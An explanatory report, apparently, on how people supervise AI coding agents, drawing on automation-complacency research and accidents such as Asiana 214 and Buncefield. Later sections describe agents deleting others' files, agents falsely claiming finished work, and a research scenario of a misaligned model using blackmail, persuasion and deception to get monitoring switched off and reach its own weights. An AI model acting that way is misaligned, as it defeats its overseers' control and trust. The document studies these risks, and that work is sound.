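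Companies tighten controls for staff as well as relaxing them. In the same survey, OpenAI said that models with "Critical" capabilities would need extra safeguards during development, whether or not it released them. It had no such models at the time. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI required staff to run GPT-6 Astra in more secure research environments after early evidence that the model might have reached that level in cyber attack.

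The restrictions changed which models researchers used more than how much work they did. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the decline. This is an improvement if the other models are less dangerous, but it also shows that restricting one model may move much of the work to another instead of stopping it.

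### Better-aimed supervision, or less of it

Anthropic argues that experienced users of Claude Code supervise differently, but not necessarily less. They watch the work and step in when something goes wrong, instead of approving every step. This would explain why experienced users both auto-approve and interrupt more often. Since users approve almost every prompt anyway, turning the prompts off may remove less checking than it seems to.

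The expertise study gives this reading some support, since experts seem to be better at getting an agent back on course. In sessions that ran into trouble, such as an error or a failed test, experts reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. Novices abandoned 19% of these sessions, while everyone else abandoned 5% to 7%. These comparisons account for differences in task type and value.

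A successful session can still include harm. An agent that deletes another team's checkpoints to free disk space and then restarts the job has given the user what they asked for. Anthropic found that in a typical session, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Overeager actions are mostly decisions about how to do something, which users largely leave to the agent.

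The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of vigilance than it looks. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run uninterrupted. Many interruptions have little to do with safety. In a sample of 500,000, users most often stepped in to give Claude missing technical context or correct it (32%), or because it was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Others stopped Claude because they already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but the published categories do not list those separately.

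A higher rate of interruptions per turn also does not prove closer supervision, because the turns may contain more actions. Suppose new users' turns contain five actions and experienced users' turns contain 12, the averages for novices and experts in the other study. Interrupting 5% of the new users' turns would give one interruption per 100 actions, while interrupting 9% of the experienced users' turns would give 0.75. This is only an illustration, because the two studies define experience differently.

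Stepping in afterwards also works only for mistakes that people can undo. On Anthropic's public service for developers, the autonomy study estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If that holds elsewhere, users can correct most actions afterwards. For the rest, the user has to catch the problem before the agent acts, which is the purpose of an approval prompt.

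Agents supply some of the supervision themselves. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. This makes it safer to leave an agent alone, provided it recognises when it should ask. An overeager agent is dangerous because it goes ahead when it should have asked, and a user who relies on its questions may never find out that it did.

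### What the data cannot settle

Experienced users may choose different tasks, and this alone could produce the rise in auto-approval. Suppose all users auto-approve 50% of sessions in an isolated copy of the code and 10% of sessions elsewhere. If new users do a quarter of their work in isolated copies, they auto-approve 20% of sessions overall. If experienced users do three quarters of their work there, they auto-approve 40%. These invented numbers give the same rise as Anthropic's study without anyone becoming more trusting or less careful.

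Harder tasks can reduce safety because people may supervise them less closely. On Anthropic's service for developers, 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. People find it impractical to approve every step of a long task, so users who take on harder work may supervise fewer steps even if they don't trust the agent any more.

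Newer models are another possible explanation, since a user who signed up in September and reached 750 sessions in February had probably switched to a better model along the way. Anthropic argues that better models were not the whole explanation, because the longest turns (the top one in a thousand) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, without sudden jumps when new models came out. That is reasonable evidence, but people don't all adopt a new model or change their habits on the day it appears, so better models could also have produced a smooth rise.

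To separate these explanations, a company would have to follow the same people over time as they do similar tasks with the same model. It would also have to find the harmful actions they missed, because a count of interruptions includes only problems they noticed.

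## Automation complacency among pilots, doctors and plant operators

For decades, psychologists have studied what people miss when they supervise automated systems, mostly in aviation, medicine and industrial control. They distinguish several problems that can all occur in the same job. Suppose an operator watches a pipeline fill a fuel tank. An automatic gauge shows the level, and an alarm sounds when the tank is nearly full.

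- Automation complacency is weaker checking of an automated system by an operator who has come to rely on it. The alarm has always worked, so the operator stops looking at the gauge.
- Automation bias is following an automated system's advice in place of one's own search and judgement. The system reports a leak at one valve, and the operator shuts that valve although other instruments point to a different one.
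- Loss of skill is the decline of an ability that the operator no longer uses. The operator sees that something is wrong but can no longer control the filling by hand.

Complacency and automation bias overlap. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) uses the term for errors of omission, in which people overlook a problem because the system did not announce it, and errors of commission, in which they follow a wrong instruction from the system. An operator who misses a rising fuel level because no alarm sounded has made an error of omission, but the lapse could equally count as complacency. Loss of skill is easier to separate because it affects even an operator who is paying full attention.

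### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating an industrial process can expand the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. Designers often automate because they think the operator is unreliable. But they leave the operator with the tasks they could not automate, which are usually watching the system and taking over when it fails.

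People are bad at watching for something that rarely happens. Bainbridge cited experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not keep watch effectively for more than about half an hour. A plant therefore needs an alarm, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks, and operators won't watch it closely once it has worked for a long time. Making them write down the readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

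Checking the computer's decisions is harder still, because it makes them faster than a person can and considers more factors. An operator cannot follow each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has little basis for judging those results. A good control system can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, which is why Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

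People who run a plant by hand carry a picture of its current state in their heads, and some used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one. An operator who has only been monitoring lacks that picture when they have to take over, and may have seconds to act. The plant is probably behaving strangely, so the job requires more skill than usual, but the operator has had less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

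Her paper is based on earlier studies, not a new experiment. Many operators in 1983 had once run their plants by hand, and she also feared that the next generation would lack those skills.

### How attention moves elsewhere

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they called the first empirical evidence of complacency's effect on performance. Across two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer. They kept the aircraft on target and managed its fuel by hand, while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for faults. The participants had to catch any faults the routine missed, and it did miss some.

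For some participants, the routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, through four 30-minute sessions. For others, it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were catching about a third of the routine's failures, compared with about four fifths for the others.

When the researchers removed the other tasks and participants only had to watch for faults, the participants caught nearly all the failures, however reliable the routine was. They were able to see the failures, but missed them when other work needed their attention and the routine seemed not to need watching.

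Limited attention became the main explanation of complacency. People shift their attention from systems that rarely need it to tasks that constantly do. An operator can therefore miss a failure while working hard on something else, whereas Bainbridge's point about vigilance concerns people with too little to do.

Workload may affect people less uniformly than this suggests. Bainbridge quotes an observation from 1972 that people let a computer assign most tasks when loads were light, but often overruled it when loads were heavy. Perhaps they trusted themselves more than the computer with difficult cases. Busy people do not always hand over control, but they do have less time to check what they have handed over.

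In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the existing research. They concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also concluded that automation bias affects both groups, that training and instructions cannot prevent it, and that working in a team does not prevent it either. This is strong evidence that experienced people are not immune, though experience and some kinds of training may still help.

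### When a better system makes failures harder to catch

The 1993 experiment doesn't show on its own that high reliability causes complacency, since the routine with constant reliability sometimes performed consistently poorly, but there is a more general argument that it does. An operator whose gauge sticks every day soon learns to check it. If it sticks once in ten years, most operators never see it happen, and every check they make takes time and finds nothing. When the gauge does stick, operators aren't checking it and haven't practised what to do.

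A more reliable system can still be safer overall, but the benefit can be lost if its operator catches a smaller share of the errors. Suppose a system makes ten errors in 1,000 operations and its operator catches 95% of them, so that an average of 0.5 errors get through. An improved version makes only one error in 1,000 operations, but the operator now catches only 30% of errors, so an average of 0.7 get through.

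But if the operator had caught only 80% of the original errors, two would have got through, and the improved system would be safer even if the operator stopped checking it altogether. With these invented numbers, complacency cancels the benefit of better automation only if the operator used to catch almost every error.

### Students and pilots with a fallible aid

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment that measured both the benefits and the drawbacks of an automated aid. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights with 100 events to respond to, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The researchers had told the students that the aid could be wrong but that their other instruments were always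 right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

The students underestimated the aid, which was 94% reliable at announcing events. On average, they put its reliability at about 81%. They relied on it anyway, perhaps because following it took less effort than checking. Warning people that a system makes mistakes may therefore not be enough to prevent automation bias.

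Even so, the aid helped the students overall. Those who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those who didn't. The aid gained them about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where it was right and lost them about six on the 12 where it was wrong. But these averages count all events equally, and if the events the aid got wrong had mattered twice as much as the rest, the students would have done better without it.

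Students taking part for course credit had little reason to be careful, so professional pilots provide a harder test. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, which show information on computer screens instead of dials. In simulated flights, the automation sometimes failed or misled the pilots.

In one of the group's scenarios, the automation falsely warned of an engine fire. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), virtually all the pilots shut down the engine, even though the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of an engine fire. A fire warning is urgent, and ignoring a real one could be fatal, but shutting down a healthy engine is also dangerous, and the pilots could have checked the other instruments.

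The researchers also varied how accountable they held pilots for their performance, but this had no significant effect. When Mosier and colleagues looked at the results afterwards, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. It is unclear whether feeling accountable made pilots check more or whether careful pilots were more likely to describe themselves as accountable. Either way, an employer cannot count on producing the same effect by announcing that staff will answer for their mistakes.

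When pilots explained their decisions, they also tended to remember signs that had never appeared. A pilot who expects other instruments to confirm a fire may later honestly report that they did. An employer who relies on people's own accounts may therefore misjudge how well they check automation.

### The crash of Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 from Seoul struck a sea wall at San Francisco International Airport, killing three of the 307 people on board. *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, the US National Transportation Safety Board's summary of its investigation, describes how the crew let the plane's speed fall too low in good weather without noticing.

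The aircraft was too high as it approached the runway, so the pilot flying chose an autopilot mode that he hoped would bring it down faster. Instead, the aircraft started to climb, because the altitude set in the autopilot was above it. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the engines back to idle. This switched the autothrottle, which can hold an aircraft's speed, into a mode that does not control speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit, including an instructor who was monitoring the approach, noticed the change.

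At 500 feet, the engines were still idling and the aircraft was descending much too fast. Under the airline's rules, the crew should have abandoned the landing. They realized at about 200 feet that they were too low and too slow, but did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer do so.

The NTSB attributed the poor monitoring of speed to expectancy (the crew saw what they expected to see), increased workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. This fits the attention account well, because the pilots were busy correcting their height and had reason to think that the automation was controlling their speed. But over-reliance was only part of the cause, as the NTSB also blamed the crew for mismanaging the descent and abandoning the landing too late. It found that the complexity of the automatic systems, poor descriptions of them in Boeing's documents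 and Asiana's training, and the instructor's inadequate supervision contributed to the accident.

Christopher Hart, the NTSB's acting chairman, said the crew "over-relied on automated systems they did not fully understand", according to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association. With a better understanding of those systems, the pilot might have realised that his speed was no longer under automatic control. Even without it, checking the speed display would have revealed the problem.

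The crew were properly qualified. Aviation Week's *Asiana Flight 214* notes that the NTSB did not blame the crash on a lack of competence and thought that experienced pilots could make the same errors. According to Flight Safety Foundation, William Bramble of the NTSB pointed out that automation reliance and expectancy had appeared in other accidents. Accident investigations can show how over-reliance contributes to a disaster, but not how often it does, because nobody investigates the flights on which pilots relied on the autothrottle without a problem. Hart said that automation had made aviation safer.

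### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) compared beginners and experts on the same cases. Twenty-seven radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious each of 50 mammograms looked. Each image came with a rating supposedly suggested by an AI system. The researchers had chosen these suggestions themselves and made some of them wrong.

When the suggestion was right, experience made little difference. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time, and very experienced ones about 82%. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were correct about 20% of the time, moderately experienced ones about 25%, and very experienced ones about 46%.

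When the advice was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the beginners, but they were still wrong more often than right. The size of the difference is uncertain, since only five of the 27 radiologists were very experienced. The study also had no group that worked without advice, so some of the images with wrong suggestions may have been harder to rate.

A similar problem occurs with language models, which give advice in fluent prose instead of a number on a scale. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues report a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They worked through six written cases with advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the researchers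 had planted errors in the advice on three cases.

Doctors who received only correct advice scored about 85% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the planted errors scored about 73%. The trial compares good advice with bad, so it doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better without a model. It suggests that much automation bias remains after a short course in AI, which agrees with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion about training.

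### Skills that fade

Better monitoring does little good if the person who notices a failure can no longer deal with it. After the Asiana crash, the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014) called for the airline to provide more manual flying, in training and on ordinary flights, to improve pilots' proficiency.

Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots' Performance* (2014) describes a study in which 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with less automation than usual. Their hand-eye skills had lasted better than mental skills such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and working out what to do next. Bainbridge had expected physical skills to deteriorate too, especially fine timing. If the simulator result holds generally, pilots need practice at thinking through a flight without the computers even more than practice at the controls.

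In medicine, the best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen during the procedure. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced such a system, where doctors performed some colonoscopies with AI and others without it.

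The researchers looked only at the 1,443 examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI system arrived and in 22.4% in the three months after. The doctors were highly experienced, so the drop was not due to trainees failing to learn the skill.

Because the study was not a randomised trial, something else may have caused part of the fall. The patients could have differed, or the doctors might have been busier. Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may not have lost skill, since three months is a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may instead have become used to a system that showed them where to look, and searched less thoroughly without it. They could probably reverse that change of habit more quickly than they could regain a lost skill.

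### Experiments with plant operators' tasks

Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin studied complacency with a process-control simulation in which people manage a spacecraft's life support. An automated aid diagnoses faults and recommends repairs. Participants can check each diagnosis by looking up particular readings, such as pressures and flows. The computer records which readings they look up, so the researchers can measure checking directly instead of inferring it from missed failures.

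Bahner, Hüper and Manzey used this method with 24 engineering students in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008). During training, they told all the students that the aid might make mistakes, but only half saw it give wrong diagnoses. Those who had seen it fail checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, but still did not check everything they needed to.

Later in the experiment, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Participants who accepted it had generally checked less than those who did not. But some participants who checked incompletely still avoided the error because they happened to look at the readings that exposed it.

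Warnings and ordinary practice seem to do little to prevent complacency, but seeing the system fail helps somewhat. Later work suggests that experiencing one kind of failure, such as an alarm that does not sound, does not necessarily make people more careful about another, such as a wrong diagnosis. Bainbridge had raised a related problem with simulators, which cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of. She recommended training operators in general problem-solving strategies as well as set responses. She also thought it would be a mistake to make a working system fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

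Some people check the right readings and still accept wrong advice. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) distinguishes three groups: people who did not look at the contradictory readings, people who saw them but discounted them, and people who looked without taking them in. Bainbridge similarly observed that people can write down numbers without noticing them. Requiring operators to open certain readings before they accept a diagnosis would help only the first group.

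The participants in these simulations were students with only hours of experience, while plant operators have years. The students were also in no danger from an explosion. The simulations show that people commonly fail to check a helpful system, but they can't show how often this causes accidents in real plants.

### The fire at Buncefield

A real accident shows how many other factors can be involved. Early on 11 December 2005, petrol overflowed from a storage tank at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London. The resulting vapour cloud exploded, starting a huge fire and injuring more than 40 people, though nobody died.

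The British regulators' official report, *Buncefield: Why did it happen?* (2011), explains that the tank's gauge had stuck. The control room's display showed a steady level while the tank kept filling, and the alarms that depended on the gauge stayed silent. A separate switch should have stopped the flow when the petrol got too high, but it failed because it lacked the padlock needed to hold its test lever in the right position. The people who fitted and maintained the switch had not understood what the padlock was for.

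Control room staff at Buncefield had come to rely on alarms to manage the filling. When the alarms failed, the supervisor had no other warning that the tank was about to overflow, and nobody noticed the failure in time. This is the problem Bainbridge raised by asking who notices a broken alarm.

But Buncefield fits the usual account of complacency less well than it seems to. In that account, people stop checking a system because it has hardly ever failed, whereas this gauge had stuck 14 times in little more than three months and nobody had properly dealt with the cause. Staff were also under pressure from a growing volume of fuel, had limited control over when it arrived, and had a single screen that could fully show only one tank at a time. They probably relied on alarms at least as much because of workload, bad equipment and poor management as because a good record had earned their trust.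 More vigilant operators might have prevented the explosion, but a working switch would also have prevented it.

### Is "complacency" a fair word?

Some researchers think operators are often unfairly called complacent. Moray and Inagaki, in *Attention and complacency* (2000), argued that a missed failure does not prove that the operator was checking too little. People with many things to watch can look at each one only now and then, and it makes sense to look least often at those that seldom go wrong. Even someone who divided their attention in the best possible way would miss some failures.

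For example, suppose an operator has 60 instruments to watch and each look takes one second. Each instrument then gets one look a minute. If one of them shows a fault for only 20 seconds, the operator has a two in three chance of missing it, even if they never stop checking.

Bainbridge mentions a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. If people check everything an automated system does, they may lose most of its benefit.

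Dekker and Hollnagel objected in *Human factors and folk models* (2004) that "complacency" merely renames the behaviour it is supposed to explain. An investigator concludes that an operator missed a warning because of complacency, but the only evidence of complacency is that the operator missed the warning. Dekker has since argued more broadly, in *The ironies of human factors* (2025), that specialists treat variation in how people work as a liability to be removed, although their own remedies, such as procedures and automation, would rarely work without it. On this view, a plant may keep running on most days because its operators habitually depart from the checklist.

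Defenders of the concept reply that researchers can measure complacency separately from its consequences. Manzey's group knew which readings were needed to verify each diagnosis and recorded which ones participants opened. Someone who skipped necessary readings was checking too little by that standard, even if the advice was correct. The 1993 experiment is also a partial answer. People with the changeable routine had the same other tasks as those with the constant one but caught far more failures, so it was possible to catch failures under that workload.

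That reply answers the charge of circularity better than it answers the objection about sensible sampling. People with a changeable routine had better reason to keep checking it, so both groups may have been acting reasonably on what they had seen. We can't call either group's checking insufficient without knowing how much harm a missed failure would do, and many laboratory experiments do not specify this. In an aircraft near the ground, the potential harm is so great that failing to check the speed is hard to defend. For a minor reading on a machine that can be switched off, a quick look now and then may be enough.

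The critics seem right that the word "complacency" assigns too much blame, but the effect it describes is real. People check reliable systems less, and even when that is sensible, they can miss a rare failure. An employer who treats this as a character flaw will look for more conscientious operators. Bainbridge's reasoning suggests changing the job instead, with alarms that fail obviously, automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap, and regular practice at working by hand.

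### What expertise protects against

Experts have an advantage once they are looking at a problem. The very experienced radiologists rejected wrong suggestions much more often than beginners did, presumably because they had a better idea of what the image showed. Bainbridge describes a similar difference in process control. When experienced operators move a plant to a new level of output, they make few adjustments and the output changes smoothly, while beginners overshoot and have to correct.

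Expertise gives much less protection against failing to look. Reading an airspeed display takes no unusual skill, but the Asiana pilots' attention was elsewhere. Experts may even have more reason to look away, since they often do several jobs at once and have seen the system work many times. They can also lose the mental skills that made them experts if the automation gives them no chance to use those skills.

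Experts therefore offer the most protection when someone points out the doubtful case to them, they have enough time to examine it, and they have information that does not come from the automated system. A radiologist who rates an image before seeing the computer's suggestion has an independent judgement to compare with it, whereas one who sees the suggestion first may only look for reasons to agree. An engineer who knows a company's systems well may recognise that an AI agent's proposed deletion is a mistake, but only if they examine it before the agent carries it out.

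## Whether careful users catch an agent's harmful actions

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how well people check approval prompts. It paid 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to take part in a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the experiment replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

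Of the testers, 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode's classifier, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%.

People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that followed 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change. The decline fits the research on complacency, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

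The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own code, so they had little to lose. An engineer whose own training job was at risk might read more carefully, and staff at an AI company know their systems better than hired testers do. Anthropic was also promoting auto mode, and the experiment supported its decision to make it the default. The classifier probably didn't score well just by blocking nearly everything, because in an earlier test on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff's sessions, it blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones.

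Even so, the result weakens the case for relying on good users to supervise well. The earlier example of a careful company assumed that staff would help to catch 95% of harmful actions. The testers would have had to do seven times better to reach that figure, and the commands they missed were meant to be obvious.

### When people do better

An independent experiment found people much better at this. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for.

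One group approved or refused each of the agent's actions, and another relied on automated review. A third group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as deleting something. This third group blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than the group that judged each action, and 14.5 points less than automated review. Human approval therefore did at least as well as automated review in this study.

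The rules failed mainly because people put off the decision. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", then approved most of the overreaching actions when the agent asked. People had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group.

Yan's figures imply that the people who judged every action blocked roughly 60% of the overreach, compared with 13.6% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. The tasks were very different, but the conditions probably explain part of the gap. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, which described each action in ordinary language. More than a third of the actions were overreach, so participants had reason to stay alert, whereas an engineer might approve hundreds of harmless commands before seeing a bad one.

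### Approving commands and rejecting plans

In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts for single actions, according to Anthropic. This doesn't prove that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts if one in a thousand were harmful. But Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval.

This may be partly because a plan is easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, which gives the user less information than a plan or a preview of the edits. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents harming people's files. Weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative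 (some involved both). An uninformative prompt might ask to run a setup script, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

Users also know what they want, which helps them judge an agent's plan more than it helps them judge a command. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers why they intervene in an agent's work. The most common reason, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

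This suggests relying on people more to judge whether an agent is doing the right thing, and less to spot a dangerous line of code. If the agent proposed deleting old checkpoints, the engineer whose training job had stopped because a disk was full might remember that another team needed them. She would be less likely to realise this from a command containing a folder name.

However, users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so a high rejection rate does not measure safety. Anthropic does not say how many of the rejected plans would have done harm. A plan made at the start would also have left out the deletion, because the agent discovered the full disk only after it began work. For the user to review the deletion, the agent would have had to submit a revised plan when it found the problem.

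In a survey of 21 mostly very experienced users of coding agents, reported in *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred the agent to check in at important milestones. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers' oversight begins when they configure an agent and plan its work, well before there is any command to approve.

### Careful people who approve without looking

Developers' own accounts of their habits are more favourable than the results of Anthropic's experiment. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default. About three quarters said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

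If people reliably checked an agent's actions carefully, more of Anthropic's testers should have refused a clearly dangerous command. The testers and the survey's respondents were different groups, which could explain the discrepancy, but people may also overestimate how carefully they check. A third of the respondents admitted that they had become less careful over time. One interviewee pointed out that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster.

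Wu and colleagues tested whether developers who review agents' code carefully are also careful about approving agents' actions. About half of their respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote. Of these, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running privileged commands or reading sensitive files, without close review. So did 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

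Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported less checking than others for six of the seven types of action.

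The survey relies on self-reports from volunteers. It doesn't show that knowing about incidents makes people careless, because people who approve more requests without looking may run into more incidents. But it is evidence against assuming that a conscientious engineer will supervise an agent closely. A company that has watched someone review code well for years still doesn't know how carefully they will check an agent's hundredth request.

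Developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands. They may be more careful in general, or seeing the changes may have made the consequences clearer.

### Comparing flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared human approval with auto mode in customers' real work. In the flagged sessions described earlier, serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Anthropic reports that auto mode did better at every severity level it tested.

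This result comes from real work, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because users chose their own mode. Those who choose auto mode may have better backups, give clearer instructions or do safer tasks. How Anthropic selected the sessions could also distort the result, since its safety systems may flag different proportions of the two groups.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each mode has 10,000 sessions and ten of them contain serious unrequested harm. If the safety systems flag those ten and 150 harmless sessions in manual mode, 6.3% of the flagged sessions are harmful. If they flag those ten and 410 harmless sessions in auto mode, 2.4% of the flagged sessions are harmful. The two modes would be equally dangerous, and the percentages would differ only because the systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode. Anthropic's comparison therefore supports its experiment only slightly.

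### Reviewing the work afterwards

Software companies can also catch mistakes when colleagues review a "pull request", a bundle of proposed edits, as they normally do before it joins the shared codebase. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows this process at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests completed per engineer.

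The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The number of pull requests had more than tripled since early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
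|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. It looks as if reviewers had a fairly fixed amount of close attention and spent the rest of their time clearing the queue. They may still have read some of the pull requests they approved without comment carefully.

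He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality, perhaps because automated review caught enough of the ordinary faults. The company did not reverse a larger share of changes, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after an AI-written change. But these measures count only problems that somebody noticed, and they cover one company over a short period. If an agent slightly weakened a safety check and every reviewer missed it, nobody would reverse the change. Subtle bugs that get past review were also the most common concern in the *Hedwig* survey, where 13 of 21 respondents mentioned them.

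Code review has a more basic limit, because reviewers examine the code and not what the agent did while writing it. A deleted checkpoint or a leaked file may leave no trace in the finished code. A company can find these in a log of the agent's actions, but only 20% of the developers that Wu and colleagues surveyed said they logged or audited agents' actions.

### When the agent misleads its supervisor

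A supervisor who pays attention to every step can still approve a harmful one if the agent describes it wrongly, which it may do without intending to deceive. In the same survey, 41% of developers said agents often claimed to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken. At Meta, an agent's bad advice led to the exposure of private data.

Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, consider a model that misleads people on purpose. They imagine a model inside an AI company that wants more freedom than the company allows, perhaps by copying its own weights to an outside server. Security software stands in its way, but employees have the authority to open doors for it. The model could try to influence them in three ways:

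- Incentives: it offers an employee a reward, or threatens to reveal something embarrassing.
- Persuasion: it argues for what it wants, or plays on the employee's emotions and biases.
- Deception: it says something false, or leaves out facts that would change the employee's mind.

In one of their scenarios, a model working on safety research gradually earns its colleagues' respect by being useful. It then asks for wider access, saying this would speed up the research. When someone hesitates to switch off a monitoring system, it points to its good record and to the suffering that delay could cause. Eventually the researchers let it work with its own weights.

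Everyone in this story might be honest, loyal and even unusually concerned about safety, and the model exploits that concern. Vetting could still help against bribery and blackmail, because it can identify people with money problems or damaging secrets. It offers much less protection when the model persuades someone with a good argument that a harmful action is right.

Dassanayake and colleagues think such attempts would probably succeed against a company without specific defences. A model used throughout a company talks to many people, so it has many chances. It may know more about a technical question than the person supervising it, and it can easily use competition as an excuse for skipping precautions.

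There are good reasons to doubt that this is happening now. In 2025 the same researchers thought current models probably could not sustain such a campaign. Part of their evidence for the threat was Claude Opus 4's blackmail in an artificial test, but later Claude models stopped blackmailing in that test. A model would also have to pursue its goal across many conversations, while employees could compare what it told them and the company could read the logs. A smaller version of the threat is more plausible, in which an agent argues its way past a single refusal so that it can finish a task.

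### How persuasive models are

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human trying to persuade them, usually for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human.

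The models were more persuasive than every group of people:

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
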